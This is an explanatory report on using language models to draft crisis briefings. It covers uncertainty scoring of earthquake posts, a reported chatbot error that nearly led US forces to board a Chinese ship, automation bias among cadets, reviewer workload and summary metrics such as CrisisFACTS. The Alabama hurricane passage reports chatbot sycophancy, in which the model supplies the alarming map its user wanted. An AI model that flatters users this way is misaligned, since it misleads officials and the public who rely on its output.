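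The second way is to ask the same question several times and count the answers. If eight of ten runs report that Alderton Bridge is open, the estimate is 80%. Disagreement between runs can reveal an unstable reading and is a good reason to check the original messages. But repeated runs take more computation, and they are not independent. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that repeated answers from one model can contain much less information than their number suggests. For example, all ten runs could repeat a false alert about the dam if it is the only alert available.

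Developers can also combine the two methods by asking for a number in every run and factoring in how much the runs agree. In *LLM-based uncertainty assessment of social media situational signals for crisis reporting*, Douglas, Delos Reyes and Kitamoto cite earlier tests in which this kind of combination worked best, and build a crisis reporting system around a simple version of it.

### Scoring earthquake posts for plausibility

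Douglas, Delos Reyes and Kitamoto used more than 200,000 posts on X, formerly Twitter, about six earthquakes: Chile and Napa in 2014, Nepal in 2015, Ridgecrest in 2019, and Fukushima and Haiti in 2021. A model first sorted the posts into categories such as affected people, damage to infrastructure, and response and recovery.

The same model then compared each post with estimates from PAGER, a system run by the United States Geological Survey (USGS). Soon after an earthquake, PAGER estimates how strongly the ground shook in each area, how many people felt it, and the likely deaths and economic losses. The model received the post, its time, the shaking intensity at its location and a summary of the PAGER estimates. It gave the post a plausibility score from 1 (implausible) to 5 (highly plausible) and a confidence score from 0 to 100.

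The confidence score is the model's certainty about its own plausibility score, so a post can be rated implausible with high confidence. Neither score is the probability that the post is true.

The model scored each post three times, with settings that made its answers progressively more varied, and the software averaged the results. Averaging loses some of the benefit of sampling because it hides disagreement between the runs. If the three runs gave plausibility scores of 1, 3 and 5, each with 100% confidence, the average would be 3 with 100% confidence.

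The system then split the posts at a plausibility of 3 and a confidence of 50, and wrote a separate report for each group with enough posts.

| Plausibility | Confidence | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Early internal briefings |
| High | Low | Monitor or verify, for example reports of bridge damage |
| Low | High | Check for a rumour or an unusual local event |
| Low | Low | Give low priority early on |

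#### Results

The published score statistics cover 28,681 posts. Many had a confidence of 100%, but the scores varied in every earthquake. The researchers measured this variation with entropy, which is zero if every post has the same score and 2.32 bits if posts are spread evenly over the five levels. The entropy of the plausibility scores ranged from 0.89 bits for Haiti to 1.82 for Napa.

This shows that the model made distinctions, but not that they were good ones. A program that assigned scores at random would reach nearly 2.32 bits, more than the model did.

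The reports for the different groups also varied, but for Chile the confidently implausible posts produced much the same report as the other groups. That report's average similarity to the others was 0.91, compared with 0.65 for Fukushima, on a scale where 1 means that two reports have the same meaning.

Douglas and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether plausible posts were more often true, that no emergency managers judged the reports, that they did not tune the dividing lines, and that other hazards may lack an equivalent of PAGER. Their model, Gemma 2 9B, is another weakness, though it would be easy to replace with a stronger one. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models of about this size tend to state near-maximum confidence whether they are right or wrong, which would explain the many scores of 100%.

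The system also scores each post separately, so three copies of the dam rumour would receive three scores. It would still need another step to remove reposts.

#### Surprising reports that are true

The main objection is that the most important report in a disaster may be the one that doesn't fit the estimates. In March 2025, a magnitude 7.7 earthquake in Myanmar brought down a high-rise in Bangkok, while the rest of the city had little structural damage. A system that relied on regional estimates could easily have marked the first posts about the collapse as implausible.

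Douglas and colleagues raise this example themselves. They reply that the system keeps such posts and puts claims it confidently judges implausible in a separate report, where an analyst can check whether they are rumours or real exceptions. The model's prompt also specifies that a post can be plausible even if it contradicts the estimates.

The reply is right that separating strange claims is better than filtering them out. But separating them protects the Bangkok post only if the model is confident that the post is implausible. If the model is unsure, the post goes into the group that analysts can leave until later. That seems wrong, since uncertainty about an alarming claim is a reason to check it sooner.

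Even if the only post about the tower is put in the right group, the model could leave it out of the summary, because it writes the report on confidently implausible claims from many posts, most of which may be jokes and rumours. Nobody ran the Bangkok posts through the system, so there is no evidence of how often it would catch such a case.

Any claim of a danger to many lives should go to a person with its original post attached, whatever its scores. On the Lenn, the dam rumour would qualify at a 5% probability, and arguably at 0.5%, because calling the dam's operator to check takes a minute.

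### Several explanations instead of one

iMMAP, a humanitarian organisation, has built a system called AISHA that considers several explanations for the same evidence. Pizzini, Rukundo and Chataigner (2026), in *From Data to Decisions*, describe it as an "agentic superforecaster". The term combines an AI agent with a superforecaster, a person with an unusually good record of predicting events. AISHA scans different sources, compares their evidence, generates alternative interpretations and assigns each a confidence level. It also lists its assumptions, and human analysts review the work at critical stages.

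For the dam rumour, such a system might suggest that the dam has failed, that the operator released water and somebody mistook it for a failure, or that the post is a hoax. This is more useful than "unconfirmed" because each explanation gives responders something to check. A planned release should appear in the operator's log, and a failure should appear at the river gauge. The list could also mislead if it omits the real explanation, because readers may assume it covers every possibility.

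AISHA's design is promising, but the published evidence for it is thin and does not show that it is accurate. Pizzini and colleagues, who all work for iMMAP, report in a conference abstract that pilots in disaster and crisis settings reduced mental overload and made analysts' judgments easier to trace. The abstract omits the number of pilots and users, any comparison with analysts working without AISHA, and how often AISHA's confidence levels were right. Superforecasters are identified by scoring their predictions, so the obvious next step is to publish AISHA's Brier scores.

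### Choosing the words

A briefing has to turn all this into a sentence or two that a tired person can use. These are some of the options for the dam:

| Wording | What it leaves unclear |
|---|---|
| Corran Dam has failed. | That there is any doubt |
| Corran Dam may have failed. | How much doubt, and why |
| Low confidence: Corran Dam has failed. | Whether the doubt is about the post, the dam or the model's reading |
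| There is a 5% chance that Corran Dam has failed. | Where the number came from |
| Three social media messages repeat one unconfirmed post that Corran Dam has failed. No word yet from the operator. | How likely a failure is |

The last wording is the best for a model-drafted briefing. It keeps the reader from assuming there were three witnesses, and it makes the next step obvious. It is also the easiest to check, because anyone with the alerts can count the messages and look for one from the operator, whereas "low confidence" cannot be checked that way.

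A percentage is more precise than words, but the 5% here depends on an invented starting chance and likelihood ratio. A percentage that a model states without any calculation may have even less basis. Percentages make sense where an agency has a record of past estimates and outcomes, as it might for river levels, but for a single rumour the evidence is more informative than a percentage.

If an agency uses words such as "likely" and "possible", it should define a few of them and use them consistently. Du and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash was good at recognising firm denials but had more trouble telling "probable" from "possible", and people may well have the same difficulty. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) includes an editing step that matches hedges to a confidence range, then varies them to make the text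 sound natural. The matching would be useful in a briefing, but a reader who sees "likely" in one line and "probable" in the next may think that the writer means two different things.

The fuller wording takes 19 words and the plain claim takes four, so a 200-word briefing doesn't have room for the fuller wording in every statement. It should be reserved for claims that would send people somewhere or keep them away. In "Rain should ease from midday", the word "should" expresses enough uncertainty.

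## Why readers act on a wrong briefing

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. An analyst had prepared the report with a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo, as Lillis and Cohen reported for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026).

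### The Chinese ship

The error began with intelligence from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii about the ship's cargo manifest. An analyst at a special operations command asked a chatbot about it. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, which closely paraphrases CNN, the chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and reached the wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

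The report circulated across the military, and officials made plans to intercept the ship. Shortly before the operation, other officials went back to the original data, found the mistake and called it off, according to Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino*.

| Step | What happened | Check that could have stopped the error |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The analyst asked a chatbot about the manifest | Compare the answer with the manifest |
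| Answer | The chatbot mixed public and secret sources | Ask which source identified the cargo |
| Formatting | AI turned the findings into a standard report | Mark the cargo claim as a chatbot's, not yet checked |
| Circulation | The report went out across the military | Have a second analyst check it first |
| Planning | Forces prepared to board | Check the evidence before aircraft take off |
| Last review | Officials returned to the original data | This check worked |

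The first five checks either failed or never took place. TechRadar points out in *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* that nobody has said publicly which procedures the report went through before it circulated. The last check is the only one known to have used the original data.

It also came very late. Boarding another country's ship takes planning, which probably gave someone time to ask where the claim came from, but an ambulance crew on the Lenn would leave within minutes of reading that Alderton Bridge was open.

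#### What the evidence for the story is

CNN's account relies on four anonymous sources, and Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes the relevant part. All four sources described plans to intercept the ship. Two said that armed personnel were preparing to board, and one of those two and a third source said that military planes were in the air. Only one source called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war."

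The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN. The news agency AFP also asked US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, and got no immediate reply, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

The public does not know the ship's name or the date, and CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying. It is also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one, and whether the analyst knew about the error. Nobody can say how China would have responded to a boarding, so "almost started a war" is one person's opinion.

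Without the manifest and the chatbot's answer, outsiders cannot tell whether the chatbot misread the cargo list, combined two sources or added something that neither contained. The case therefore shows fairly well how a false statement can gain authority, but it is poor evidence of how chatbots produce false statements.

Some retellings made the story sound better supported than it was. Ynetnews attributed the boarding party and the aircraft to all four sources. TechRadar attributed the two quoted remarks to two different people, and its headline changed the nuclear components to nuclear arms. All these outlets relied on CNN, so a reader who counted each one as confirmation would repeat the mistake of counting reposts about Corran Dam.

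Three US senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked for investigations by inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs. Their letter doesn't confirm the story either, because it cites public reports, as Gulf News explains in *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*. An inspector general with access to the manifest could establish much of what is still unknown.

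One of CNN's sources said this was not an isolated case. That claim is hard to assess, but the military uses chatbots so heavily that even a very low failure rate would produce many failures. TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million people used the Pentagon's GenAI.mil service in its first five months and entered tens of millions of prompts. If one prompt in a million led to a serious false report, there would be dozens of such reports. The false reports that officials catch in time are also the ones most likely to reach the news.

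### A hurricane graphic in Alabama

Emergency offices have had smaller failures of the same kind. In October 2026, Grist reported that a county emergency manager in Alabama had made an inaccurate graphic with a chatbot and published it. The graphic showed where Hurricane Isaias might hit the coast with a "sting jet", a narrow band of very strong wind that meteorologists usually associate with storms outside the tropics.

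The story came from Laura Myers, who directs the University of Alabama's Center for Advanced Public Safety and had heard it from a meteorologist. Myers said the manager wanted local officials to focus on the risk to the county, and the chatbot "did what he wanted it to do". The request may have been part of the problem, because a chatbot that tends to produce what its user wants is more likely to supply an alarming map than to reply that the forecast doesn't support one. Defense One (2026) describes a Princeton paper that found this tendency, known as sycophancy, gives users false confidence and reinforces what they already believe.

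The meteorologist caught the error only after publication, and Grist reports no resulting harm. It also reports that most emergency agencies forbid staff to use generative AI, and that experts think many use it anyway, often through free or personal accounts. A ban that staff ignore may be worse than no policy, because staff who break it have a reason not to mention the chatbot to whoever checks their work.

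The Alabama manager looked at the graphic first, but an app that automatically turned police radio into crime alerts could send a misheard word to thousands of phones without anyone reading it beforehand. Recipients would have no recording to check it against.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on what a machine's output includes or leaves out instead of checking for oneself. It leads to two kinds of error, which psychologists call errors of commission and errors of omission. An error of commission is acting on wrong output, as a duty officer would by sending an ambulance over Alderton Bridge. An error of omission is failing to act because the output doesn't mention a problem, as when the officer sends nobody to Rowan House because the briefing leaves it out.

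The ship case only partly fits this description. The analyst may well have shown automation bias, but the officials who planned the boarding had received what looked like an ordinary intelligence report. They may not have known that AI was involved. In that case, they were trusting a colleague, and training them to be wary of AI would have done little good.

Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, warned of this a year before CNN's story. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* argues that leaders may not know that AI has shaped the assessments they read, and that a real crisis may leave no time to ask.

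#### An experiment with cadets

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy with 702 members of the public from nine countries. Everyone in the public group was 25 or younger and had attended university, to match the cadets.

Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, each person had ten rounds with a limit of seven or ten seconds. They gave an answer, received advice from what the survey described as either an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right. In some rounds, participants received no advice.

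The measure of automation bias used only the five easier rounds, in which a person could see enough of the aircraft to work out the right answer.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all these rounds, including those in which the AI was right, which makes them look reassuringly low. When the AI's advice was wrong, cadets had an 8.3% chance of following it and members of the public an 18.2% chance, as estimated by a statistical model.

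Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the gap, though they say they cannot prove it. Their results give little support to the part about AI, since knowledge and experience of AI did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice. The public group also scored close to the 50% expected from guessing in the practice rounds, and people who are guessing have good reason to listen to advice. A difference remained after the model adjusted for practice scores, so skill probably isn't the whole explanation. The gap may also reflect changes between 2022, when the public took the survey, and 2025, when the cadets did.

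The figures for rejecting correct advice have a bigger problem. According to the paper, they cover only rounds in which the AI contradicted a person's first answer. But 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, or 1,180 in total, and AI advice was given in 44% of rounds, which makes about 519 rounds with advice. The same calculation for the public gives about 1,580. Both results are almost exactly the totals in the table, so the researchers seem to have included rounds in which the AI agreed with the person. If so, people who were right the first time, received matching advice from the AI and kept their answer were counted as rejecting that advice. The rejection rates of 44% and 45% would then reveal very little about how often people turn down good advice, and they could not support the paper's conclusion that this was much more common than following bad advice.

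The experiment also tested only the first kind of error. It didn't test whether people notice when the AI leaves something out, which is the more worrying error for a briefing because models seem to omit more than they invent. Cadets sorting pictures of aircraft in ten seconds are in a different situation from an emergency manager reading a page of text at the end of a night shift.

#### Good tools and tired readers

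A more reliable tool can make its users less careful. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a tool that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A likely reason is that people who check many briefings and find them correct come to see checking as a waste of time. Models may make fewer errors as they improve, but readers will catch a smaller share of them.

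Readers may act on a wrong briefing even when they know that the model makes mistakes. Defense One describes a study at Wharton, a business school, in which people who used language models spent less and less time examining the results and relied on the AI's judgment even when they knew it was wrong. The researchers called this "cognitive surrender." If that description is accurate, a warning at the top of a briefing will do little to stop readers from relying on it.

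Some of CNN's sources worried that younger analysts, who grew up with these tools, would trust them too readily. The West Point study cannot test that, because both of its groups were young.

### What makes a briefing look reliable

#### Format and polish

The second use of AI in the ship case did as much damage as the first. If the analyst had forwarded the chatbot's answer unchanged, at least some readers would probably have asked about the evidence. Instead, the answer arrived in a standard format that, according to Ynetnews, military decision-makers are used to treating as reliable.

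Trusting a report because it followed the standard format was reasonable for a long time. Writing in that format took training and effort, so it was weak evidence that a trained person had examined the facts. A chatbot can now produce the same headings in seconds, whether the facts are right or wrong, so readers can no longer infer much from the format about the work behind it. Emergency managers face the same change, because a situation report with a number, a date and tidy sections used to mean that someone had called people to gather the information.

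Good writing can also lead readers to trust a wrong briefing. When a county in New Mexico warned of flooding on the San Juan River, its alert began with the words "Breeched banks." The misspelling showed that someone had typed the message in a hurry, and a careful reader might have called to confirm the details. A chatbot would have corrected the spelling, leaving readers without that sign of haste.

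#### Labels

Shanahan recommends that leaders require assessments supporting decisions about nuclear weapons to disclose any use of generative AI. The ship case is a good argument for extending this requirement to other intelligence reports, since a label might have prompted someone to ask about the cargo sooner.

A label that only mentions AI may not make readers more careful. In the West Point study, cadets changed their answers 6.5% of the time after advice from an AI and 6.1% after advice from a human analyst. For the public, the figures were 12.1% and 11.1%. Neither difference was statistically significant. A more specific label, such as "A chatbot identified the cargo, and nobody has compared this with the manifest", would tell readers what to check. Because the admission is slightly embarrassing, it might also prompt the writer to check the manifest first.

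Labels that state confidence change behaviour, at least for some readers. The survey described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing. Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time after advice from a well-tested adviser and 4.6% of the time after advice from one still in testing. Among the public, the rates were almost the same, at 11.7% and 11.4%.

Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response as a sign of good judgment. In real life it would be, because testing is usually evidence that an adviser is reliable. But in the experiment, the label made cadets more willing to change their answers even though the well-tested advisers were no more likely to be right. A confidence label in a briefing would have the same effect if the model's confidence were poorly calibrated, and would steer the most attentive readers towards the wrong statements.

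#### Citations and explanations

A citation helps readers who open it, but for others it mainly makes the sentence look checked. In the humanitarian reports that Decostanzi and colleagues tested, nearly one claim in four lacked full support from its citations. Few people have time to open every citation in a crisis. Quoting the source's words beside the claim would make checking quicker, particularly for a short message such as "Alder Bridge reopened to all traffic."

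Explanations can also increase misplaced trust when they are simplistic or hard to follow, especially among people who know little about AI, according to research that Kahn and colleagues cite. The same research found that the most effective designs get readers to question the output and verify it independently. A paragraph from the model justifying its claim that Alderton Bridge is open would probably sound convincing, because it would be as fluent as the original mistake. Messages 9 and 11 side by side would be shorter and would show the duty officer the error.

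### What a reviewer has time to find

Suppose that an emergency office receives 20 AI-written briefings a day with 30 statements in each, and that a reviewer needs one minute to find the source of a statement and compare the two:

20 × 30 × 1 minute = 600 minutes = 10 hours

That is more than one person can do in a shift, even without breaks or work on the emergency itself. If the reviewer has only an hour, each briefing gets three minutes and each statement gets six seconds. The office could then truthfully say that a person reviewed every briefing, even though the reviewer had only about enough time to read each statement.

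The work also gets duller as models improve. If 1% of statements are false, the reviewer can expect six errors among the 600. At 0.1%, assuming that the errors are independent, the chance of finding none at all in ten hours of careful checking is

(1 − 0.001)⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55

A perfect reviewer would therefore find no errors on more than half of all days, and could easily start to skim.

HDX Signals avoids most of this because it issues few signals and keeps its summaries short, which is not an option for a system that produces a new briefing every hour for every county.

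Staffing is a problem even for organisations with large budgets. In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor them after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division was allowed to hire 10 people but had filled only three posts by February. An organisation this short of staff is unlikely to check every AI-assisted report, although the survey covered weapons and tools under development and so is not evidence about the analyst's chatbot.

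#### Finding what is missing

The ten hours cover only what the briefings contain. To find omissions, the reviewer would also have to read the alerts. Reading all 12,000 at five seconds each would take 16 hours and 40 minutes. A random sample of 600 would take 50 minutes but would have only a 5% chance of including the single call from Rowan House.

Even in a very short text, omissions are easy to miss. The San Juan alert said that the river had breached its banks and the water was rising, told people to evacuate, and said McGee Park was open for people and pets, and apparently for motor homes. Jeannette Sutton, a disaster researcher at the University at Albany, had an AI model from the company EM1 rewrite it for Grist. The new version identifies the county, tells people to move to higher ground and warns them to stay out of floodwater. It also leaves clearly marked blanks for the location,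 the evacuation area and a source of updates, details that a worse model might have invented.

Sutton considered the new alert far better, and it is, but it no longer mentions the breached banks or the motor homes. The breach could matter a great deal to someone judging whether the water will rise slowly or all at once, and the mention of motor homes might matter to someone who has one. Nothing in the new alert indicates that anything is missing. A reader can find both omissions in seconds by comparing the two versions, but only because the original is about fifteen words long.

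A recent example of a missing fact is the missile strike on an Iranian school in late February 2026, which killed an estimated 120 children. Investigators found that the US military had missed an intelligence analyst's note identifying the target as a school, and that its computer systems did not share data properly, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which cites the Los Angeles Times. The military was using AI to select targets in that war, but it is not established that AI caused this mistake.

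### Ignoring a useful briefing

A reader can also cause a disaster by rejecting correct output. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output in favour of their own wrong judgment. Researchers use the term "algorithm aversion" for the habit of rejecting a machine's advice too readily.

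Suspicious reviewers can make results worse overall. Suppose a duty officer makes 100 yes-or-no decisions from AI briefings, and 95 of the briefings point to the right choice. Accepting every briefing leads to five mistakes. If the officer instead catches three of the five errors but also overrules ten correct briefings, two of the original mistakes remain and there are ten new ones, for a total of 12.

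This count gives every mistake equal weight, although some are worse than others. Sending an ambulance over a damaged bridge is much worse than holding it back for ten minutes to confirm that the bridge is open, so some unnecessary caution is justified. But checking is still better than general distrust, because an officer who looks at the original message can catch the error about Alderton Bridge without also rejecting the correct report that Alder Bridge has reopened.

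The alternative to an AI draft is usually a draft by a busy person, which may be worse. Before a mudslide killed 23 people in Montecito, California, officials told residents of a "voluntary evacuation zone" to stay alert and be ready to leave, although most of them should have left immediately. Clearer wording might have saved some of the victims, but no software would have changed the minds of others who did not want to evacuate for the second time in a month.

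Rob Dale, who runs emergency management in Ingham County, Michigan, told Grist that AI would "probably" do better than an official who sent their only alert 15 years ago and now has a chemical plume approaching. Dale would let a chatbot draft such an alert but would want to control when it went out. The emergency manager in Alabama also had that control, but published the graphic without noticing the error, which took a meteorologist to spot.

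## Measuring what a briefing contains and what it leaves out

The duty officer on the River Lenn needed four facts: Rowan House needed ambulances, Alder Bridge was open, Alderton Bridge was closed, and nobody had confirmed that the dam had failed. The 08:35 briefing gave none of these correctly. But a checker who split it into eight statements would find five correct: those about the flooding, the water level, the power cut, the rest centre and the forecast.

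Precision is the share of a briefing's statements that are correct, and recall is the share of the required facts that it includes:

precision = 5/8 ≈ 63%

recall = 0/4 = 0%

Researchers often combine the two in an F1 score, which is low if either one is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision can be measured from the briefing and its sources alone, but measuring recall also requires a list of facts the briefing must contain, and the result depends heavily on who writes that list. If the list also included the water level, the power cut, the rest centre and the forecast, the same briefing would have a recall of 50%.

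### Comparing a briefing with a reference

The measures that take the least work compare the briefing with a reference, which is a human-written summary of the same event, so nobody has to write a list of facts.

ROUGE counts shared words or short runs of words. ROUGE-2 uses pairs of neighbouring words:

ROUGE-2 recall = word pairs in both texts / word pairs in the reference

Some metrics score a summary by the share of the reference's adjacent word pairs that it repeats. Suppose the reference reads "Alder Bridge has reopened to all traffic", which contains six pairs. A summary that reads "Alderton Bridge has reopened to all traffic" names the wrong bridge and could send an ambulance over a damaged one, yet it repeats five of the pairs and scores 0.83. "Vehicles can cross at Alder Bridge again" is correct but repeats only "Alder Bridge", so it scores 0.17.

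BERTScore compares meanings instead of exact words. It gives each word an embedding that depends on the words around it. For recall, it finds the most similar word in the briefing for each word in the reference, then averages those similarities. For precision, it matches each word in the briefing to the reference in the same way. This gives credit for paraphrases, so "vehicles can cross" would score better than under ROUGE. But "open" and "closed" appear in much the same contexts, so a sentence with the wrong one can still score well.

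Both measures also assume that the reference is a good summary. *CrisisLTLSum* (Rajaby Faghihi, Alhafni and colleagues, 2022) contains 1,000 timelines of tweets about local fires, storms and traffic incidents, with summaries written by paid workers. For a grass fire near Fresno, one worker mentioned the advice to drivers but left out that there were no evacuation orders, and another did the reverse. A briefing could lose marks for including either fact, depending on which summary was the reference.

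### Checking statements and facts

A second group of measures splits a text into single statements and tests each one. Entailment checks use a model to test whether a source supports a statement, meaning that anyone who accepts the source must also accept the statement. The share of supported statements measures precision. This check should flag the sentence about Alderton Bridge, but it can pass outdated facts and false rumours that appear in the alerts.

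Running the check in the opposite direction can find omissions. The software splits the alerts into statements and tests whether the briefing supports each one. This would flag Rowan House's request as missing, but it would also flag hundreds of jokes, prayers and outdated closures, so it only works if the statements that matter are identified first.

Question-based measures also check a briefing against its source. A model writes questions about the source, answers them from both texts, and compares the answers. The question "Which bridge has reopened?" would expose the confusion over the bridges on the Lenn. But if none of the questions covers who needs rescue, the briefing could get full marks despite omitting Rowan House.

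In one method, people list in advance the facts a briefing should contain, and an assessor or a model marks which ones are present. This gives the clearest measure of omissions because it identifies each missing fact. It also takes the most work, and it can't detect the omission of a fact that isn't on the list.

### Language models as judges

An LLM judge can perform any of these checks, or read the sources and the briefing and give a score. It handles paraphrases far better than ROUGE. It can also give more weight to a lost "not" than to a lost adjective, and explain its verdict. An agency could check every briefing this way for much less than the cost of a human reviewer.

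Judgments about whether a summary includes a given piece of information are still rough. Lin and colleagues had GPT-5-mini and two clinicians label whether hospital summaries reflected each of 300 sentences from patients' notes. The clinicians agreed with each other on 81% of the sentences, while the model agreed with one clinician on 71% and the other on 69%. Some of that gap reflects borderline cases, since a third annotator who did not know the source of each label sided with the model in 26 of the 58 cases where both clinicians disagreed with it.

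The choice of judge also affects the result, since judges disagreed widely about lost attributions in news summaries. LLM judges can favour longer answers, the answer they read first, and text from their own model family. Developers can reduce these biases by swapping the order of the answers, limiting their length and using a judge from a different company. They should also have people mark a sample of the same briefings, because a high score may only mean that the judge missed the same things as the model that wrote the briefing.

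A judge that looks for omissions among 12,000 alerts also has to notice the call from Rowan House without anyone pointing it out.

### CrisisFACTS

CrisisFACTS tested summaries of real disasters against lists of facts. It ran in 2022 and 2023 as part of the Text Retrieval Conference, an annual set of research competitions that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sponsors. *CrisisFACTS* (McCreadie and Buntain, 2023) describes the first year, and *CrisisFACTS 2023* (Buntain, Horne and colleagues, 2023) describes the second.

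Each team received news articles and posts from Twitter, Reddit and Facebook, split into pieces of about a sentence. *DQNC2S* (Rege Cambrin, Cagliero and Garza, 2024) lists 180,286 pieces over 15 days for Hurricane Florence, one of the larger events. None of the streams included emergency calls.

The organisers gave each event about 50 questions. They took these from the ICS 209, a form American responders use to report an incident's status. General questions included how many people were affected and which areas were being evacuated. Wildfires had extra questions about how fast the fire was spreading, and hurricanes had one about where the storm had made landfall.

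In CrisisFACTS, each team's system returned a ranked list of facts for each day of an event. Each fact had to be a short sentence that made sense alone, with a time, an importance score from 0 to 1 and the items that supported it. The organisers then cut every list to the same length, so systems could not raise their scores by returning everything, which would be easy but would not help a responder.

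#### From a fixed list to pooled facts

In 2022, assessors wrote the list of facts before they saw the systems' output, using the event's Wikipedia page, the news articles it cited and the tweets that earlier assessors had marked as high priority. Then they matched the output to the list. The best systems covered 20% to 21% of the facts. The systems also returned many relevant facts that were not on the list, and these did not count toward their scores.

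In 2023, the organisers built the list from the systems' own output. They took each run's 32 most important facts for a day (a run is one complete set of results from one system) and merged any that had a BERTScore similarity of at least 0.91. Assessors then labelled the pooled facts:

| Label | Meaning | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Useful | Clearly helps to fill in the ICS 209 form | 1 |
| Redundant | Repeats an earlier fact in the same day's summary | 0.5 |
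| Poor | Possibly useful, but confusing or missing a critical detail | 0 |
| Lagged | Already covered on a previous day | 0 |

At least two assessors labelled each event, and the higher score counted when they disagreed. The two main measures were

comprehensiveness = total score of the facts a run matched / number of pooled facts with a score above zero

redundancy = total score of the facts a run matched / number of facts it matched

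The second name is confusing because a higher score is better. It works like precision, while comprehensiveness works like recall.

Suppose the pool for one day has 90 useful facts and 10 redundant ones. A run that matches 12 useful facts, 4 redundant ones and 4 lagged ones scores 14 points. Its comprehensiveness is 14/100, or 14%, and its redundancy score is 14/20, or 70%. Even a run that matched the whole pool would reach only 95% comprehensiveness, because each redundant fact adds half a point to the numerator and a full point to the denominator.

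Giving lagged facts no score makes sense in a crisis, because an evacuation order from the day before is no longer news. But a system that reported a road closure at 23:00 scored as well as one that reported it at 07:00. *Processing Social Media Messages in Mass Emergency* (2014) reports that an earlier track at the same conference did penalise late information.

#### The 2023 results

Eleven teams submitted 27 runs. *Multi-Query Focused Disaster Summarization via Instruction-Based Prompting* (Seeberger and Riedhammer, 2024) describes one of the best, which used Llama 2 13B, a small open model. For each question, a keyword search found 250 items and another model kept the 30 most relevant. Llama then listed facts that answered the question. This run averaged 16.0% comprehensiveness across ten events, compared with a track mean of 7.8%, and scored above the mean on every event.

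| Run | Comprehensiveness | Redundancy (higher is better) | BERTScore against the assessors' facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best GPT-3.5 run | 17.5% | 53.6% | 0.615 |
| Llama 2 13B run | 16.0% | 49.9% | 0.650 |
| Hybrid run with GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 41.5% | 0.652 |
| Track mean | 7.8% | 28.3% | 0.596 |

The hybrid run, from a team called IDACCS, had the highest BERTScore of all the runs with published results, but its comprehensiveness was below average. The ranking of runs by BERTScore had a correlation of 0.59 with the assessors' ranking (1 is perfect agreement), so the two put about four in five pairs of runs in the same order. That may be good enough for a researcher who wants to discard the worst of 20 designs, but not for an agency that has to choose between two good ones.

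A technical limit probably made the similarity scores worse. Seeberger and Riedhammer note that the model behind BERTScore could read only 512 tokens, but the summaries of whole events were far longer. The score therefore reflected only some of the days.

The references also differed greatly from each other. The Wikipedia summaries had an average ROUGE-2 score of 0.04 when compared with the assessors' facts. In 2022, the top systems scored closer to each human reference than the other human references did, and McCreadie and Buntain took this to mean that the systems wrote better summaries. A likelier explanation is that Wikipedia and an incident report are written for different readers, and that neither is a good standard for scoring the other.

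#### Why the scores were so low

The length limit alone ruled out high scores on busy days, so a score of 16% does not mean that responders would have missed 84% of what they needed. If the pool had 200 scoring facts, a run whose 32 entries each matched one fact could score at most 16%. Seeberger and Riedhammer give the limit as 20 entries, which would lower the maximum to 10%.

The daily results fit this explanation. For the event with the most labels, average comprehensiveness rose from 6.3% on the busiest day, when assessors applied the "useful" label 507 times, to 15.2% on the last day, when they applied it 23 times. But 15.2% is low for a quiet day, so the limit can't be the only reason.

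The merging rule may also have lowered systems' scores. Buntain and colleagues suggest that the 0.91 threshold was too strict, so the same fact in different words stayed in the pool as several facts. A system that correctly reported it once would then get credit for only one of them.

Some of the low scores reflected poor responses. Seeberger and Riedhammer examined 30 of their model's responses by hand and found that only 60% contained a relevant fact. In a third of the cases, the search had returned nothing useful. Of 59 facts the model generated, 8% were wrong.

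Pooling also made the scores too high in one respect. A fact that no system found never entered the pool, so no system lost marks for missing it. If all the systems had overlooked Rowan House, the care home would not have appeared in the results. The 2022 method could have caught this if an assessor had read about the care home.

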